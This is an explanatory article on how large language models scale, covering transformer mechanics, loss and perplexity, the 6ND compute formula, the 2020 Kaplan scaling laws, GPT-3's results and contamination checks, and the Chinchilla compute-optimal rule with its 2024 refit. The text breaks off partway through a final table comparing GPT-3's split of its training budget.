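# The Scaling of Large Language Models, from GPT-3 and Chinchilla to Today's Assistants

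## What is a large language model, and how is its scale measured?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Most models whose design is public are versions of the transformer, an arrangement of calculations that eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published in 2017. Since 2020 developers have improved the models mainly by using more computation to train them. To follow that history, we need to measure how far off a model's predictions are and how much computation its training took.

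A large language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word.

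Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "chocolate", "it" and "your". Most of these probabilities are tiny, and together they add up to 1. To write text, the software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the sentence and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce longer text.

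### Inside a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and a second to produce the output. Language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, keep only the second stack, without its link to the first.

The calculation starts with a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer and 12,288 in GPT-3. The next step, attention, ignores word order by itself, so the model first adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues tried both fixed sine waves and vectors learned in training for this, and the two worked almost equally well.

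Attention is the part that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it by three matrices of learned numbers. Take the position of "like". The layer forms the dot product of its query with the key at every position so far (multiply matching entries, then add them up) and divides each result by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the scores for "I", "really" and "like" were 0, 1 and 2, the weights would be 9, 24 and 67 percent. The output at "like" is the sum of the three value vectors in those proportions. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k for the length of a key:

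Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The division keeps training stable. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one position. Small changes to the parameters then hardly alter the output, so training gets little information about how to adjust them.

"Chocolate" comes after "like", so the layer sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without this mask, the model could copy the right answer during training. The mask also lets the model make a legitimate prediction at every position in one pass, so a 2,048-token passage gives 2,048 training examples. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original Transformer had 8 heads per layer, and GPT-3 has 96.

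After attention comes a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it four times as long, replaces every negative entry with zero (later models use smoother variants), and multiplies by a second matrix that restores its original length. The model adds the output of each attention and feed-forward step to that step's input, so each vector accumulates changes as it moves through the model. The original transformer repeated the pair of steps 6 times, and GPT-3 repeats it 96 times. Finally, a matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

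The entries of all these matrices are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their count, N, depends almost entirely on the number of layers and the width d of the vectors. The attention matrices in each layer hold about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward matrices about 8d², so N ≈ 12 × layers × d², the approximation Kaplan and colleagues use. For GPT-3, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. The token table adds 0.6 billion, for a total of about 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion.

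### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A new model's parameters are random, and so are its predictions. In pre-training, developers run a very large amount of text through the model. For each batch of text, software measures the prediction error, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The text needs no labeling because it already contains the right answer at every position. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues report training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, in batches that grew to 3.2 million tokens, which works out to roughly 100,000 rounds of adjustment.

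Pre-training produces a base model, which is designed to continue text and do little else. Post-training is all later training, on worked examples, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. Raschka describes pre-training as giving the model its knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. This is a useful first approximation, but post-training can add more than this description suggests.

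Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed during inference, so what a user types affects the answer only as part of the input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,450 words at the ratio above.

### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of prediction error is cross-entropy loss, or simply loss: the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model's probabilities for the example sentence were these (the numbers are made up):

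| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.025 | 3.69 |

The three logarithms add up to 8.99, and their average, the loss, is 3.00. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 20. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

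Because the loss is a logarithm, even a small drop of 0.1 anywhere on the scale cuts perplexity by about 10 percent. The loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token that the model assigned a probability of one in ten thousand adds 9.2 to the sum, while a token assigned one in two adds only 0.7.

Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A predictor can serve as a compressor by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. The shortest achievable average code length is the loss converted into bits, so a loss of 3.00 is about 4.3 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on this equivalence and describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing a compressor trained on a very large corpus. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure.

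Perplexity scores can be compared directly only when models are tested on the same text, because perplexity depends on what the model has to predict. GPT-3 scored 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an old collection of annotated English, where the previous best model of its kind had scored 35.8. It scored 3.0 on LAMBADA, which tests only the prediction of a passage's last word, but this doesn't mean it was seven times better at LAMBADA than at the Penn Tree Bank. The tokenizer also matters, since a vocabulary that cuts text into smaller pieces gives a different average per piece.

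The test text must also be new to the model. Brown and colleagues dropped several standard tests because the passages, many of them from Wikipedia, were in GPT-3's training data. They kept the Penn Tree Bank because it predates the modern internet. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI recently avoided this problem by measuring 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out material from its own codebase, which makes their scores comparable. Outsiders cannot rerun the test, and a score on OpenAI's code may not carry over to other kinds of text.

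### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Nearly all the computation in a transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Running one token through a model with N parameters, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

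Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook by engineers then at Google DeepMind, shows why this costs twice as much. Going back through each matrix, the software has to compute two things: how the loss depends on the matrix's own parameters, and how it depends on the matrix's inputs, which the layer below needs in order to continue the calculation. Each takes as many operations as the forward multiplication did. That makes 4N for the backward pass and 6N per token in all. Over D training tokens,

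C = 6ND

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, checked the two-to-one ratio with a profiler that counts operations on real networks. The first layer had a ratio of one to one, as expected, because no layer lies below it, and every other layer had a ratio of two to one. They tested only small image-type networks, and the profiler miscounted some operations, but the reasoning applies to any deep stack of matrices. Adjusting the parameters with the widely used Adam method takes about another 18 FLOP per parameter for each batch. This is negligible for a GPT-3 batch of 3.2 million tokens, where the two passes take about 19 million FLOP per parameter.

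For GPT-3, the training compute is C = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need ten years to do that many. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chip, which peaks at 125 trillion low-precision operations per second. If the chips averaged 30 percent of that, a normal figure for large runs, training took about 97,000 chip-days, or a little over three months on a thousand chips.

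Because the formula multiplies N by D, training a model half the size on twice as much text would have taken the same amount of computation. The formula doesn't determine which of the two models would predict better. It can also be used to estimate the computation needed for inference, which uses only the forward pass and takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token that GPT-3 reads or generates. Processing 900 billion tokens, three times the number in its training text, would therefore take as much computation as training did.

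The formula 6ND leaves out some of the computation. It counts multiplications by parameters, but attention also multiplies queries by keys, and values by attention weights, for every pair of positions, without using any parameters. This extra computation per token grows with the length T of the passage. How To Scale Your Model puts it at T/(8d) of the rest, where d is the number of entries in each of the model's vectors. For GPT-3 that is about 2 percent, and Brown and colleagues ignored it. For a model with d of about 8,000, the extra computation equals the rest at about 64,000 tokens, and on a million-token passage with ordinary attention it would be some 15 times as large.

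The formula also holds only if every token uses all N parameters. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so N should be the number of parameters active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, a tenth of them active, takes about as much computation per token to train as an ordinary model with 100 billion. Comparing one model's total parameter count with another's active count is therefore misleading.

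The developers of most of today's leading commercial models publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to estimate the compute used in training. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of models, describes two ways to do this. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run. If that isn't possible, the second compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and one labelled "speculative" by a factor of about 30. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 successor to GPT-3, relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time and is labelled "speculative".

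## Why was GPT-3 built so large, and what could it do?

OpenAI built GPT-3 on the bet that a larger language model would perform better, and its researchers had measurements to support it. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model, its training text and its compute grow, and they saw no sign of the trend flattening. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving.

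### The 2020 scaling laws

The team trained many transformers, from a toy with 768 parameters to a model with 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured each model's loss on pages held back from training. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model. Three quantities did matter, and the loss followed a power law in each of them:

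L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

N and C are as before, and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Each formula holds only when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are the main finding because they determine how much the loss falls with each doubling of N, D or C, which is the same percentage from any starting value.

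| What grows | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, well divided | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

These returns diminish steeply. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. But the returns were dependable, and a modest cut in loss can produce a large cut in perplexity. By the parameter law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and as much training text as it could use would reach a loss of 2.30, and one with 175 billion would reach 1.60, which cuts perplexity from 10 to 5.

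Nobody had a theory that explained the scaling laws, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that this made it hard to know when to trust them. The curves also have to flatten eventually, because no model can predict human writing perfectly.

### How to spend a growing budget

Because C = 6ND, a developer with ten times the compute can train a model ten times as large, use ten times the text, or do some of each. To find the best division, the team fitted a formula for the loss of a model partway through its training:

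L = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of rounds of adjustment, counted as if each round used a very large batch of text. The size term, which contains N, is the loss the model would reach if training went on forever. The training term, which contains S, is the loss that more training would remove. On a fixed budget, a larger model has a smaller size term but gets fewer rounds, so its training term is larger. Their sum is lowest when the training term is about a tenth of the size term.

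The advice that follows is to train a big model and stop early, with its loss still some 10 percent above where it could end up. Researchers at the time usually trained to within about 2 percent. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer who switched could reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, an eighth of the rounds and 65 percent less compute. As budgets grew, most of the increase should go into size:

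N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that, with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data."

GPT-3 followed this advice. Brown and colleagues tabulated the training of earlier models next to their own, and dividing tokens by parameters shows how sharp the break was. (Tokens here include repeated passes over the same text.)

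| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 250 billion | 700 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | 355 million | 2 trillion | 5,600 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 | 3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ |

For GPT-3's compute, the formulas give an even larger ideal size of roughly 300 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter. By OpenAI's own estimate, choosing a smaller model made little difference, because a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

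Kaplan and colleagues warned in the paper itself that their laws would eventually conflict. Under this advice, the amount of training text grows so slowly that, at some scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. They put the conflict at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute a few months later. The advice on dividing a budget did turn out to be wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later traced the error to details of how Kaplan's team had counted compute and tuned its runs.

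### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

A lower loss is worth paying for only if it makes a model more useful, and OpenAI had some evidence of that from GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary web pages contain many examples of tasks being carried out, such as a French proverb followed by its English translation or a question followed by its answer. They reasoned that a program that predicts such pages well enough has to learn something about translating and answering questions. To test this, they trained four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million pages linked from Reddit posts that scored at least 3. They then gave the models standard language tests that the models had not been trained to do.

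GPT-2 could do many of the tasks, mostly badly. When the researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, it wrote rough summaries that scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, it had an F1 score of 55, compared with 89 for people. F1 runs to 100 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it answered 4.1 percent correctly, over five times the share for the smallest of the four models. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right.

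These weak results still suggested that a bigger model would do better. Scores rose with size across the tasks, and even the largest model fitted its training text only loosely. It did about as well on new pages as on the pages it had trained on, and performance on both was still improving as models grew.

OpenAI trained eight GPT-3 models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest was ten times the size of any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences between them came from size and the compute it requires. About 60 percent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of that archive is junk, so Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish its pages from those of curated collections, and kept mainly the pages that resembled the curated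 ones. They also removed near-duplicates. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The rest of the mix was books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. Training used the better sources more often than their length alone would warrant, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

The loss followed the predicted curve, with at most a slight bend, for a hundredfold increase in compute beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered.

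### Learning from the prompt

Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning: developers collected thousands of labelled examples and trained the model further on them, which changed its parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put the task into the prompt, the text the model is asked to continue. They tested three kinds of prompt:

- Zero-shot: an instruction in plain language, such as "Translate English to French", and the item to work on.
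- One-shot: the same, with one worked example.
- Few-shot: as many worked examples as fit into the context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100.

In a few-shot translation prompt, the model is given several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a final untranslated English sentence. The most likely continuation is the French translation of that sentence. This is called in-context learning. The examples affect the output only through attention and have no effect on later prompts. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer instead of having it write one.

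The table compares GPT-3's scores on six of the tests with the best earlier result on each. Nearly all of those results came from systems trained on the task being tested.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, % correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
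| LAMBADA (last word of a passage, % correct) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue, F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (English exams, % correct) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3's most striking success was on TriviaQA. The system that had scored 68.0 could search 21 million documents for the answer, while GPT-3 relied only on what its parameters had retained from training. T5-11B, which also worked without documents but was fine-tuned on the questions, had scored 50.1.

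Examples in the prompt usually helped larger models more. On Natural Questions, they raised the smallest model's score by 1 percentage point and the largest model's by 15. On LAMBADA, they lowered the smallest model's score from 43 to 22 percent but raised GPT-3's from 76 to 86 percent. GPT-2 had often failed this test by giving a word that could sensibly come next but could not end the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples show that the answer has to be a single final word, but only the larger models benefited from them. The pattern had exceptions, such as TriviaQA, where examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 16 points and the full model's by 7.

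GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do. With examples in the prompt, it got these shares of 2,000 random problems right:

| Problem | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
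| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit sums only half the time and other arithmetic problems less than a tenth of the time. (Researchers later disputed whether jumps like this are real or come from the way tests are scored.) Memorization cannot explain much of the larger model's success. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

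### Did it learn the tasks or recognize them?

The examples in a prompt probably show a model which of its existing abilities to use, so "learning" may be too strong a word. A model that has read millions of translations doesn't learn French from a few dozen more. To test for something closer to new learning, the researchers made up tasks that were unlikely to appear on the web. In one, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between every two letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these from an instruction alone, 45 percent after one example and 67 percent after a hundred. Since it could hardly do the task without examples, it seems to have learned at least part of it from the prompt. But no model of any size could spell a reversed word forwards, even with a hundred examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the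 prompt or recognizes ones from training, and suggested that the answer varies by task.

OpenAI also tested whether people could tell GPT-3's writing from a human's. About 80 Americans per model read 25 short news articles, around half of them generated from real headlines, and judged which ones a machine had written. Readers were right 86 percent of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent for the smallest GPT-3 model and 52 percent for the largest, where guessing would give 50 percent. These articles were about 200 words long, but readers also scored 52 percent in a smaller test with 500-word articles.

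### Where it failed

The lower rows of the results table show two failures, QuAC and RACE. On both, GPT-3 scored about half to three-fifths as high as the best fine-tuned systems, and examples in the prompt added only 1 to 3 points. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The seven smaller models scored no better than guessing, which gives 33 percent. GPT-3 with examples scored 34 to 37 percent on the first two rounds of questions and 40 percent on the third and last. GPT-3 was also at chance when asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

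Many of these tasks involve comparing two pieces of text or going back over a long passage. Brown and colleagues suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is badly suited to this, and they proposed building a model of GPT-3's size that reads in both directions. Developers of later assistants mostly kept the left-to-right design and improved on such tasks by other means. GPT-3 was a 2020 base model with no post-training, and in free writing it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

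### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may have already seen the questions it is later tested on. This is called data contamination, and it can raise a model's score through memory rather than ability. Radford and colleagues had checked GPT-2 for it by measuring what share of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also appeared in the training pages. The average was 3.2 percent, compared with 5.9 percent for the overlap between the test sets and their own official training sets.

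OpenAI tried to keep test questions out of GPT-3's training text. It searched the text for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test and cut out the passage around it. A bug made the filter miss long documents such as books, and by the time the team found out, retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead measured the effect of the overlap. For each test, they marked as "dirty" every question that shared a run of words (8 to 13 words for most tests) with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining clean questions with its score on the whole test.

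A quarter of the tests had more than half their questions marked dirty, meaning they overlapped with the training data, but most scores barely changed when those questions were removed. On LAMBADA, 43 percent of the questions were dirty, and the model's score on the clean ones was within half a point of its score on the full set. Over 90 percent were dirty on QuAC and two other reading tests, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage and not the questions or answers. The results on two other tests were more doubtful. The training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, the model scored 3 points lower on the clean questions than on the full set. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop on PIQA, which suggests that the dirty questions were easier,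 but the team could not prove this and marked both results with an asterisk.

The check cannot catch reworded questions, because it looks for matching runs of words. The clean questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, which would hide or exaggerate an effect. Still, scores on many tests did not change, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain GPT-3's results in general.

### The race that followed

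Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and they named learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning and training on images as ways to go further. Most of the other large developers first built larger models. In December 2021, DeepMind presented Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in *Scaling Language Models*. It was the largest of a family of six models, the smallest of which had 44 million parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion.

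The amount of training text hardly changed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher as trained on 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion. Gopher therefore had about one token per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG about half a token.

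## How should a training budget be split between model size and data?

In March 2022, three months after presenting Gopher, DeepMind concluded that the model was far too large for its training compute. A model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as much data, would have predicted text better. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, replaced the 2020 advice with a simpler rule that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla, and researchers now use that name for the rule too.

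### Three ways to find the best split

The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. No run completed a full pass through the collection, so the loss on each new batch measured performance on unseen text. The team then worked out the best split in three ways.

One method uses the training curves. The researchers trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted the loss of every run against the compute used so far. Small models lead at first because they process more text for the same compute, but then their loss levels off and larger models overtake them. The lower edge of the curves, called the envelope, shows the lowest loss any model reached for each amount of compute. At 1,500 points along the envelope, the researchers recorded the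 size of the best model and the number of tokens it had been trained on. Both grew as C^0.50, the square root of compute.

Another method holds compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one. Because C = 6ND, the model size then determines the number of training tokens. With 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 167 billion tokens and one with 10 billion gets 17 billion. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a valley, because the smallest models are too small to use all their text and the largest get too little text for their size. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. The best size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. When they repeated the experiment on web text alone, both exponents were 0.50. On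 computer code, they were 0.53 for size and 0.47 for tokens.

The last way fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Theory for much simpler networks suggests exponents of about one half, but the team's fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so real models improve more slowly.

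With this fit, the best model size grew as C^0.46 and the best number of tokens as C^0.54. These exponents are close to the other results, but small differences in an exponent produce large differences over a long extrapolation. The table shows how much training text each method calls for at a given model size.

| Parameters | Training curves | Equal-compute valleys | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
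| 1 billion | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

The training curves and the minima of the fixed-compute loss curves both give 20 to 27 tokens per parameter at every model size, which is where the 20-to-1 rule comes from. The fitted formula gives 27 for the smallest model and 94 for the largest. The DeepMind team attributed this gap to a slight curvature in the data, but most of it turned out to come from a mistake in the fitting.

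### Deriving the best split from the formula

The formula makes it possible to calculate the best split directly. For a fixed budget C, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Raising N makes the size term smaller and the data term larger. A 1 percent increase in N cuts the size term by about α percent, and the matching 1 percent decrease in D raises the data term by about β percent. The loss is lowest where these two changes cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives the same condition:

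αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are nearly equal, the best model has a size term and a data term that are about equal. The 2020 formula gave such different advice because its exponents, 0.077 and 0.76, were far apart, so the best model under that formula has a training term only a tenth as large as its size term.

Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

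When α equals β, the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.2 times as large and is trained on about 3.2 times as much text, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The 2020 advice was to put most of the increase into model size.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, the model built to test this, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and Gopher 5.0 × 10²³, which the paper treated as the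 same budget. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's vectors are half as long.

| Test (% correct) | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE, high school (English exams) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
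| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, and a panel of forecasters had not expected the best model to reach 63.4 percent until June 2023. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks. Chinchilla takes only a quarter as much computation per token to run as Gopher.

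Part of this gain came from changes in the training set-up rather than the new split. Chinchilla used AdamW, a newer version of the Adam method for adjusting parameters, and its training software kept a more precise copy of them. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, Chinchilla's set-up clearly beat Gopher's. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. The team therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench than to tests of plain text prediction.

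A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split. For a training budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 advice gives a model with 4.7 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gives one with 2.9 billion. The team trained a model close to each size in the same way, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. At full scale, the team could compare only Chinchilla and Gopher.

### The error in the third fit

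In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI explained why the formula had disagreed with the other two methods. DeepMind had not released its measurements, but it had published a chart showing each model's size, compute and loss. The researchers extracted the position and color of every point from the chart's graphics file and recovered data from 245 runs, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the formula again.

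| | E | A | α | B | β | Best size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit (2022) | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | C^0.46 |
| Refit (2024) | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | C^0.51 |

DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. It looks for the constants that minimize the error and stops when further changes barely reduce it. The team had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement look so small that the program stopped before reaching the best values. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this. The published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens.

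The early stop also explains why DeepMind's range for the exponent of the best model size, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

The old and new constants predict similar losses for the models in the study but divide the loss differently between the formula's terms. At 100 billion tokens, the data term is 0.30 with the old constants and 0.20 with the new ones, and the new fit's higher value of E makes up most of the difference. Extra text therefore appears able to remove much more of the loss under the old constants. Besiroglu and colleagues put the old formula's best split at about 70 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives about 20, in line with the other two methods and the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

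The best ratio of data to model size is still somewhat uncertain, especially for large models. For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refitted formula is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. However, loss changes little near the best ratio. If the refitted constants are right, a model trained at 4 tokens per parameter on a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 18 percent more compute to match one trained at 20, and a model trained at 40 would need about 7 percent more.

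### GPT-3's budget, split again

The rule can be applied to GPT-3, which took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Dividing the budget by 120 and taking the square root gives N = 51 billion, and 20 times that is about one trillion tokens. Putting both splits through the refitted formula gives these losses:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
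|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's split | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
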